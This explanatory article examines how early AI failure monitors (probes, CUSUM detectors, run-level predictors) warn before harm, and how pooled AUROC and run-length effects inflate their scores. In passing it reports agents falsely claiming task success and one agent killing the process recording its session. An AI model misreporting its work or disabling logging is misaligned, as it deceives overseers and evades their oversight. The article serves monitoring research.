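# Leading and lagging indicators of failure in real-time AI decision systems

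## What makes an indicator of failure leading or lagging?

Some AI systems, such as a chatbot that approves refunds or a delivery robot that decides whether to cross a road, make decisions that take effect within seconds, without a person checking each one first. Failures in these systems usually produce signals. A leading indicator is a signal that changes before the harmful event, early enough for a person or an automated system to act. A lagging indicator appears only after the event, sometimes long after.

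### One wrong refund, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop lets an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, handle its returns. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. On Monday night a software update breaks the lookup of purchase dates for older orders. On Wednesday a customer requests a $240 refund for headphones bought ten weeks earlier. The agent tries twice to look up the order, gets an error both times, and proceeds as if the purchase were recent. It writes an approval and a payment command. Two seconds later the money leaves the shop's account, and the shop cannot recall it. An accountant notices the odd refund three weeks later, and an engineer needs another week to trace it to Monday's update.

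| Point on the timeline | In the refund case | Signals that first appear around then |
|---|---|---|
| The fault arises | The update breaks the date lookup | Drift, a change over time in the data that the system receives (here, more missing dates) |
| The model settles on a decision | Wednesday, at some moment after the failed lookups | Tool errors and retries just before; the model's internal activations |
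| The output appears | The agent writes the approval and the payment command | Uncertainty scores for the words written; the model's statements about its own confidence |
| The action takes effect | The payment service accepts the command | Total step count and timing of the run |
| The harm occurs | The money leaves, two seconds after the command | The account balance |
| Someone notices the harm | Week three | Audit findings, complaints |
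| Someone traces it to the system | Week four | An incident report that names the cause |

Tool errors, retries, step counts and timing go together under the name telemetry: whatever an operator can record from outside a running system.

The failed lookup lags the fault by almost two days, so its error message is useless for catching the broken update before it affects a customer. But the message comes several seconds before the payment, which makes it a leading indicator for anyone who wants to stop the refund. "Leading" therefore describes a relation between a signal, an event and the time a response takes, and calling a signal leading means little without specifying all three.

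The moment when the model settles on its decision is the hardest to pinpoint. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model would call a tool before it had generated anything, in some cases before the first word of its reasoning. When they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, the behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, which suggests that the probe had detected something that influences the decision.

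Some decisions form later than others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's final answer before it writes any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, they scored above 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social situations, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped the models most. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose whether to intervene or hold back, the decision did not appear in the activations until late in the reasoning. Even before the reasoning began, though, a probe could identify the kind of situation, out of five, about half the time. All of this work measured choices rather than failed tasks or harm, so it shows when a decision formed but not that anyone could have recognised it as a bad one.

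### Usable lead time

Lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm, or to the onset of the failure, the first moment at which the failure has begun. It is positive when the alarm comes first. An operator can use only what remains of it after the response:

**usable lead time = lead time − time needed to respond**

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm as the agent writes the payment command, 2 seconds before the money leaves. An automatic block that takes 0.1 seconds can stop the payment with 1.9 seconds to spare, but a supervisor who needs 10 seconds to read the case and press a button is 8 seconds late. The alarm is therefore a leading indicator for the block, but for the supervisor it falls between the two definitions, because it comes before the harm but too late to prevent it.

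Ten seconds is also optimistic for a person who is not already looking at the screen. From January 1, 2027, Californian businesses must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule doesn't cover internal alarms, but it gives an idea of how quickly a staffed desk responds. A 2-second warning is useless to a desk that takes 15 minutes. The shop can lengthen the warning without changing the alarm by holding every refund for an hour before paying. The alarm then comes 3,602 seconds ahead, which leaves the 15-minute desk 45 minutes to spare.

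Studies of language models often measure lead time in tokens, the word fragments a model produces. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to warn before a model gets stuck repeating itself, which spoils the response. On two of the three models tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, that is roughly 3 to 5 seconds, which is enough for an automatic stop but too short for most people to react. Warnings that a whole task will fail can also leave little time. In the tests of *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task will fail, the competing methods' alerts arrived just before the attempt ended.

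One answer is to shorten the response time. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes an auditing model that returns "continue" or "alarm" at every step, so that an operator can halt a run when the decisive error first becomes visible, before it leads to an irreversible file write or outside request. The paper advises against treating the alarm as a hard kill switch, because a false alarm stops useful work, and recommends graded responses or a human in the loop where safety is critical. This advice is sensible, but a person in the loop slows the response, so an alarm that comes early enough for an automated response may come too late for a human one.

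### Where the distinction comes from

Economists were the first to distinguish leading from lagging indicators. In 1937 the American recovery from the Great Depression stopped, and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best indicate when the new recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns had a list ready in six weeks. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1983) tests a 1950 successor to that list against later data. Its leading group, which included share prices and new orders for durable goods, still usually led, but not always. At business peaks, the share of timing comparisons that showed a lead rose from 80 percent before 1938 to 89 percent between 1948 and 1975. At troughs, it fell from 81 to 71 percent.

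Like the failed lookup, bond yields can be both a leading and a lagging indicator. Mitchell and Burns put them at both the top and the bottom of their list because yields tend to fall before business revives and rise some time afterward. Moore's *When Lagging Indicators Lead* (1983) examined the whole lagging group from 1885 to 1975 and found that these series, when inverted, had the longest leads of all. Excluding a few unusually long cycles, their upturn came on average ten months before the leading series turned down. Moore thought the link was causal because interest rates, production costs and debts rise late in a boom and then discourage the new investment that the leading series record.

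Chemical plants and refineries adopted the terms "leading" and "lagging" indicator, and major accidents made the use of such indicators more urgent. After an investigation into incidents at BP's Grangemouth site, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) worked with industry on ways to monitor hazardous plants. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), HSE tells companies to set a leading and a lagging indicator for each critical control, which it calls dual assurance. The leading indicator comes from routine checks on the control, and the lagging indicator counts weaknesses revealed by incidents, including those that cause no injury or damage. In 2007, the Baker panel, which examined BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, criticized the company for relying on lagging measures.

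In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) found that neither document used "leading" and "lagging" consistently. For example, if a safety alarm fails during a scheduled test, the failure is a leading indicator by HSE's formal definition, because a routine check revealed it. But HSE also describes leading indicators as measures of input and lagging indicators as measures of outcome, and by that description the same failure is a lagging indicator.

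Hopkins also thought the Baker panel had misdiagnosed BP. The company was tracking injuries such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with explosions. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material at Texas City rose from 399 to 607 in two years. Those escapes were a lagging indicator in the panel's own usage, but they were the figures to worry about. Hopkins cared whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate, and thought it "ultimately of little consequence" whether people call the measure lead or lag. An industry can use its fatality rate to manage safety, but a single site may go years without a death, so it has to count something more frequent.

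The journal *Safety Science* ran a special issue of responses to Hopkins. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) groups Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson, who kept the distinction but disagreed about its meaning, separately from Woods and Wreathall, who wanted to discuss questions they considered more pressing. Hopkins replied in *Reply to comments* (2009), which, as Mazri summarises it, separates an absolutist from a relativist reading. In the absolutist reading, all indicators fall before or after one event, usually the escape of a dangerous substance, whereas in the relativist reading each control has its own before and after.

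Mazri also suggests that the terms worked better in economics because economists largely agree on what a turning point looks like: a bend in a series of numbers. In safety, the turning point might be an accident, a weakened barrier or a change in the organisation, and people who have different events in mind will disagree about which indicators lead. *The Role of Leading and Lagging Indicators in OSH Performance Management* (2020) quotes the safety specialist Manuele, who asked in 2009 whether the differentiation "becomes gibberish".

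*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017 and found that injuries, the standard example of a lagging indicator, were associated with later deaths. Each additional reportable injury that involved no lost workdays was associated with about 4 percent higher odds of a fatal event at the same mine the following year, after adjustment for hours worked. Near misses showed a similar pattern, though *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* classifies them as outcomes. An association of that size would be a poor warning for any single mine, and it may partly reflect dangerous mines staying dangerous. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of leading and lagging indicators.

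Hopkins's indifference to the labels suits a refinery manager who reviews totals over months. It suits a two-second payment much less well, because people can intervene only if the alarm comes before the event. The idea that an indicator is leading or lagging relative to a particular control still applies. The failed lookup is a lagging indicator for the control "purchase dates are available" and a leading one for the control "no wrong refund goes out".

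### Counting hits and false alarms

A typical monitor produces a score and raises an alarm when that score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more healthy cases. De Negri and colleagues fix theirs before the test, using a separate set of responses to find the lowest threshold that flags no more than a chosen share of healthy responses, such as 5 percent. The shop might allow 10 percent and then test its monitor on 1,000 refund runs, 50 of which end in a wrong refund.

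| | Wrong refund | Correct refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, early or late, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that raise one, here 95 of 950 runs, or 10 percent. This rate needs a unit, because when a run has thirty steps, a 10 percent rate per step produces far more false alarms than a 10 percent rate per run. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a real failure, here 40 of 135, or about 30 percent, and it drops when failures are rarer.

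Most studies report AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.0. The shop's data contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the failed run had the higher score in 42,750 of them (counting any tie as half).

None of these measures accounts for when an alarm comes. Suppose 25 of the 40 correct alarms came before the refund was paid and 15 came after. The detection rate is still 80 percent, but the shop had a chance to stop only half of its wrong refunds, and fewer if the response was slow. AUROC also ignores timing, so De Negri and colleagues grade a monitor separately on classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before the onset.

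### Failed tasks and harm

In the shop's case, the wrong decision and the loss happen almost together. Studies of AI agents mostly record wrong decisions without any resulting loss. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by customer-service agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. A program compared the final state of the environment with the state the task called for, and 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of these, the agent had claimed success. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database, the reverse of the shop's mistake. A real customer would have lost that money, but the customers were software, and Advani measured task failure.

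Most studies measure failed tasks, largely because a program can grade thousands of runs without anyone reading them, and enough runs fail to yield a stable detection rate. Harm is harder to study because a real person or company has to suffer it. It may surface weeks later, someone has to trace it back to the system, and the businesses that usually hold the records have little reason to share them. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm just to measure when an alarm goes off.

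Task failure is an imperfect proxy for harm, because many failed tasks hurt nobody and an agent can do damage while completing a task successfully. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit of agents' runs that found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75 percent of them irreversible. One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. A monitor trained only on pass and fail marks would classify that run as healthy.

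*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity when one occurs. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, an agent that breaks a rule in 10 percent of tasks with an average severity of 0.1 has the same risk as one that does so in 1 percent of tasks with a severity of 1.0. The second agent might delete a production database, and over the same number of tasks it produces a tenth as many failures that researchers can use to test an alarm.

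## How are lead time and false alarms measured, and what inflates the scores?

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms has to collect more evidence before raising any alarm, which takes time. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name "quickest change detection", and their results give a rough minimum for how late a good alarm will come. The theory assumes that the monitor's score responds to the failure, but recent work on AI agents and robots suggests that much of the apparent accuracy of many published scores comes from other factors.

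### Fewer false alarms mean later alarms

In the textbook version of the problem, observations arrive one at a time. They follow one probability distribution while the system is healthy and another from some unknown moment onward. The detector should raise an alarm soon after that moment and rarely before it.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation x, it computes how much better x fits the changed system than the healthy one: ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. It adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

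**Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0**

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. If a score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in a healthy system, and averages 1 with the same spread after a fault, then ℓ(x) is x − 0.5. Readings of 0.3, −0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.8 bring W to 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.8, so with a threshold of 2.5 the alarm goes off at the fifth reading.

Before the fault the total keeps sinking back to zero. Afterwards it climbs, on average, by D per reading, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, setting the threshold at the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms gives a simple approximation:

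**average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / D**

At one false alarm per 1,000 observations, a one-standard-deviation shift takes about 6.9 / 0.5 ≈ 14 observations to detect. At one per million it takes about 28, so cutting false alarms a thousandfold only doubles the delay. Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the delay, because D falls from 0.5 to 0.125. At one false alarm per 1,000, detection then takes about 55 observations.

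*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as false alarms become very rare, no other method has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. The formula for the delay is slightly off at everyday settings. For a one-standard-deviation shift and one false alarm per 465 observations, it gives 12.3 observations, while the statistics package JMP computes an average of 10.4. The same JMP page shows that accumulating evidence shortens the delay. A Shewhart chart, which judges each reading separately, needs about 44 observations even though it raises false alarms slightly more often.

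This delay runs from the change, whereas an operator cares about the harm. The two are related as follows:

**lead time before the harm = time from the change to the harm − detection delay**

An alarm comes before the harm only if the time between the change and the harm is longer than the detection delay. Suppose that in the online shop described earlier, the date lookup normally fails for 2 percent of orders and Monday night's update raises that to 12 percent. D is then about 0.12, and at one false alarm per 1,000 lookups the average delay is 57 lookups. With 50 lookups a day, the alarm comes early on Wednesday, before that day's wrong refund is paid, but the shop also gets a false alarm every 20 days. If it allowed only one false alarm per million lookups, or one in 55 years, the average delay would grow to 115 lookups and the alarm would come on Thursday, after the refund had been paid.

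The deadline can also fall well before the harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved simulated robot runs at regular checkpoints and restarted them many times to find the last point from which the robot still had at least an even chance of completing its task. Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, only 14 had such a point if the robot carried on, and 34 did if it could also try a scripted recovery move. In the other 32, neither response gave even odds at any checkpoint tested, so an earlier alarm would have been little help unless the operator was willing to start the task again.

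Real monitors also take much longer than the theoretical minimum to detect a failure, because they don't know the two distributions. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to 2,700 language model responses in which human annotators had marked the hallucinated words. The data record errors in text, but not whether those errors caused a task to fail or did harm. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens after the onset. The fastest detector took an average of 11.5 tokens, counting only the 24 percent of onsets it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the response, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, depending on the detector. A delay averaged only over the failures a monitor catches can therefore look five times shorter than the delay an operator would experience.

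Measuring the false alarm rate per token rather than per response makes a large difference. The responses averaged about 120 tokens, so if each token carried an independent 1 percent risk of a false alarm, about 70 percent of healthy responses would trigger one. To keep the rate at 1 percent per response, the monitor would need a rate near 0.01 percent per token, which would increase its detection delay.

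### Hard tasks can look like failing runs

The delay formula takes D as given, but for a real monitor, researchers have to show that the score changes at all when a run goes wrong. Most studies of AI agents do this by computing AUROC over runs pooled from many different tasks. This AUROC can be high even when the monitor cannot distinguish a failing run from a healthy one on the same task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, and solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

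Ten of the 20 runs failed, which makes 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both runs are attempts at the same task and have identical scores, so each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900, although it is 0.500 within each task.

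The general formula splits the pairs in the same way:

**pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks**

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task in both runs. It is 0.18 in the Django example, but it shrinks rapidly as benchmarks grow, because each added task creates far more pairs with other tasks than within itself. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93 percent of pairs came from different tasks or, in collections that covered several models, sometimes from different models. With w that small, a monitor could go from perfect to useless at distinguishing runs of the same task, and its pooled AUROC would fall by less than 0.001.

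The team then built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. On 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the oracle reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. Reported scores for published failure predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

An operator could not use this oracle on a new task, because it would have no earlier attempts to count. A more realistic predictor, which used only the task description and the name of the code repository, scored 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs. But on LiveClawBench, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of work, a predictor that used only the difficulty and subject labels assigned by the benchmark's makers scored 0.826. Predictors that used data from the runs scored lower, at 0.732 to 0.752.

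The within-task scores early in a run are much less impressive than the pooled ones. The failures here are all failed tasks.

| Runs | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
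| SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | Across the checkpoints tested | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

The rise on SWE-agent could come from short runs dropping out, since a run that ends at turn eight cannot appear at turn ten. In a check limited to runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth. So there is some real signal, but it gets stronger only as less time remains to act on it.

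Monitors built by other groups did no better. Automata, which models an agent's run as a sequence of states, had a published pooled AUROC of 0.799. The team's reconstruction of it reached 0.806 on complete runs but only 0.507 within task after one turn. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting failure early, had a pooled AUROC as high as 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, so that score must come entirely from the task. Its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

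Researchers tested whether a model's activations carry information that its visible behaviour does not. They replayed SWE-bench runs by two open models, each of which had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of turns one, three, five and ten. The average within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. Only one combination of turn and layer, at 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests.

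The probes could find a signal when one existed. They scored 1.000 on an artificial feature that encoded the outcome, and they could recover the repository's name almost perfectly from the real activations. A much simpler predictor, with three features that measured only the length of the run so far, beat the best probe on pooled AUROC at all four turns but scored about 0.50 within task. For the first model, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, though a weak signal of around 0.53 could have gone undetected. The probes were also linear and read only one token per checkpoint, so a richer method might find more.

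Stronger models may be harder to monitor. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, and the team treats this as an association. Still, it is a reason to be wary of monitors tested only on small or old models.

Two studies of single responses found the same confusion. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether a reasoning model will solve a maths problem. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problem. Bulut also notes that many studies collect only one attempt per problem. In that case w is zero, and no pooled AUROC can show that the probe has detected anything about the attempt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports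 a milder drop for the logit gap, a measure of how certain a model is about its tokens, from 0.799 pooled to a modest but above-chance 0.583 between answers to the same question.

Within-task AUROC has to hold the model fixed as well as the task. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined seven models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks once. (Assunção is also an author of the Django study, so this is not a fully independent check.) The model's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 between runs of the same task, while predictors based on the content of the run scored 0.60 to 0.61. When the generally stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors did worse than chance, at about 0.42, because they had mostly learned to recognise weak models.

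An operator who wants to prevent a failure may not care whether the warning comes from the task or from the run. Task difficulty gives the earliest warning, because the operator can give a task that is likely to fail to a person before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found difficulty very useful for deciding where to use computation. They replayed recorded runs with a limit of 2 million tokens. One agent solved 167 tasks when it began with those that another model had often solved and that used few of the agent's own tokens, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. But difficulty can't help an operator decide whether to stop a particular run, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score.

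Monitors would have to be far better to decide which runs to stop early. In further replays, simulated monitors of known quality could stop a run after five turns, leaving more tokens for other tasks. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors that were actually tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no gain until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

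These thresholds apply to saving computation. A shop trying to stop wrong payments loses more from a missed failure than from an interrupted run, so it could reasonably accept a weaker monitor. But a monitor that scores 0.50 is no better than chance at choosing between two runs of the same task.

Within-task AUROC covers only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which made up 22 to 28 percent of cases in the three main collections. So it cannot show whether the monitor would have raised an alarm early, late or never on a task that an agent fails every time.

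### A clock can look like a monitor

In robot studies, a typical test run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot keeps trying until it reaches a time limit. Failed runs therefore last longer, and a rule such as "raise an alarm at step 35" will catch nearly all of them without using any camera images.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how far such a rule can go. They calculated the result as balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. A clock that goes off at step τ catches every failed run that lasts longer than τ and leaves alone every successful run that has already finished. The best balanced accuracy that a clock can achieve is therefore:

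**ceiling = ½ (1 + D⁺)**

where D⁺ is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. (It has nothing to do with the D in the delay formula.) If all successes are over by step 30 and all failures continue to step 38, D⁺ is 1 and the clock can be perfect. If both kinds of run always last equally long, D⁺ is 0 and the clock can only guess. Anyone can compute this from the lengths of the runs, before building a monitor. Li and colleagues did so for 25 published sets of robot runs, and the ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

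Li and colleagues then tested a clock-based version of FIPER, the monitor from Römer, Kobras and colleagues' *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). FIPER raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions look uncertain at the same time. It sets both thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses successful runs to limit false alarms. Li and colleagues replaced FIPER's scores with the number of steps elapsed and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

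| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted | FIPER at a quarter of the maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
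| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | Too few successful runs |

On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712. All 198 failed runs lasted until the 38-step limit, and almost none of the 102 successful runs did. FIPER caught about as many failures as the clock but raised an alarm in 56 percent of successful runs, compared with 6 percent for the clock.

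The clock was more accurate because its alarms came after the successful runs were over, so its accuracy doesn't make it the better warning system. Römer and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and proposed a time-weighted accuracy, which gives a detected failure less credit the later the alarm comes. An alarm halfway through the maximum time gets half a point, and one at the very end gets none. By this measure the clock was not significantly better than FIPER on any of the five tasks, and it was clearly worse on stacking and rope folding. Judging from the PushT figures, the clock's alarms came about nine-tenths of the way through, and FIPER's about a third of the way through.

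Time-weighted accuracy doesn't remove the problem entirely. A clock could still have beaten FIPER on two tasks if the best step had been chosen in hindsight, with 0.646 against 0.617 on stacking and 0.570 against 0.554 on PushT. Time-weighted accuracy is also a poor substitute for lead time, because it measures how long after the start of the run an alarm comes, regardless of when the failure began. An alarm at step 2 may be a lucky guess if the robot did nothing wrong until step 30, but it still gets almost full credit.

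Comparing runs at a fixed time removes the clock's advantage. Li and colleagues chose a step, kept only the runs still in progress at that step, and checked which had raised an alarm by then. All these runs have lasted equally long, so a clock gives the same output for each, and its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5. At a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER was slightly above chance on sorting and stacking. On PushT, it was not distinguishable from chance at any of the fixed times tested. The method needs enough successful and failed runs still in progress, and on the chair task only two successful runs were left.

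A controlled experiment confirmed that the clock's accuracy comes from the rule for ending a run. Li and colleagues ran a robot model, GR00T N1.7, through 816 new simulated episodes. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode lasted equally long and 0.965 when the same episodes ended at success.

The team also tested how much a monitor gains from camera images when it already has the elapsed time and the robot's own movements. In 1,248 further episodes on two tasks, the images raised AUROC by 0.0035, well below the minimum useful improvement of 0.02 that the team had set in advance. The movements already reflect what the robot's camera picked up, and other visual monitors might do better. Neither this test nor the audit of FIPER compared the time of an alarm with the time a failure began, and both counted only unfinished tasks as failures.

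Run length can also leak into the evaluation of software agents. Some studies test a predictor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first quarter. In a 40-turn run, that is turn ten, but at turn ten nobody knows that the run will last 40 turns. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata at the 25 percent mark, its AUROC was 0.630. When they tested it at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of the run to read, its AUROC was 0.566. The run's final length alone, which is known only afterwards, gave an AUROC of 0.614.

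### What a claim about lead time must report

- The event that the lead time counts down to (the onset, the harm, or the last moment when recovery was possible) and whether that event was a failed task or harm to someone.
- The lead time over all failures, including those the monitor missed, next to the time that the intended response needs.
- The false alarm rate with its unit, at a threshold chosen on other data. When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on one half of the test runs and scored it on the other, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on rope folding.
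- Within-task AUROC from repeated attempts by the same model, next to the pooled figure and the score of a predictor that uses only the task.
- The rule that ends a run, and the score of a clock put through the same procedure.
- A comparison at fixed times among runs still in progress, with the number of failed and successful runs left at each.

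## Do a model's internal activations give warning before it fails?

A language model computes its activations before it produces each token, so they are the earliest signal a monitor can read during a run. How much warning they give depends on the failure. Probes raised an alarm before most repetition loops in two of three models, and can flag many dangerous requests before the model replies. The evidence that they can warn of a wrong answer or a failed agent run is much weaker.

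### How a linear probe works

Each token passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every layer adds its result to a running list of about 4,000 numbers, the residual stream. A linear probe takes that list, h, as it stands after one chosen layer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

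**s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

If the list held only the numbers 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 and b = −1, the total would be 0.24 and the score 0.56.

Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until failing cases score high and healthy ones score low, so the choice of label determines what the probe can do. De Negri and colleagues, whose probes warn of repetition loops, labelled every token as positive starting 256 tokens before the onset, so that training would reward a high score while the text still looked normal. A probe for harmful requests can learn from one label per prompt. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) average the activations over all the tokens of a prompt and compute a single score from the average, before the model has written anything.

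The threshold depends on the highest score in each healthy response, because one alarm at any token counts against the whole response. With 1,000 healthy responses and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, an operator ranks the responses by their highest scores, from high to low, and sets the threshold just above the 51st score, so that at most 50 responses cross it. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare.

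The model computes h anyway, so a linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probe uses about one-millionth of the compute of a second language model that does the same job about as well.

Probes slow a live server more than one would expect from the amount of arithmetic they add. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a somewhat larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, on a server with 64 simultaneous users. The server held back each token until its score arrived. Output fell by 4.8 percent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6 percent. To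 run a probe, the operator also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

### Warnings before a repetition loop

De Negri and colleagues measured how far ahead a probe can warn of failure. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the main test set, 3 to 9 percent of responses fell into a loop that lasted until the 4,096-token limit. A language model marked the start of each loop, and human reviewers checked every mark in the test data. The study measured task failure rather than harm.

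The table gives results at a false alarm budget of 5 percent of healthy responses (a negative lead time means a late alarm).

| Model and monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | Detected loops with an alarm before the onset | Median lead time, tokens | False alarm rate per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | +172 | 5.6% |
| Apertus, adapted probe | 0.998 | 100% | 72% | +232 | 4.6% |
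| Llama, probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | +137 | 5.4% |
| Mistral, probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | −108 | 5.2% |
| Mistral, adapted probe | 0.995 | 99% | 39% | −44 | 4.5% |
| Apertus, length rule | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | −3,276 | 0.2% |
| Apertus, random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | −985 | 5.0% |

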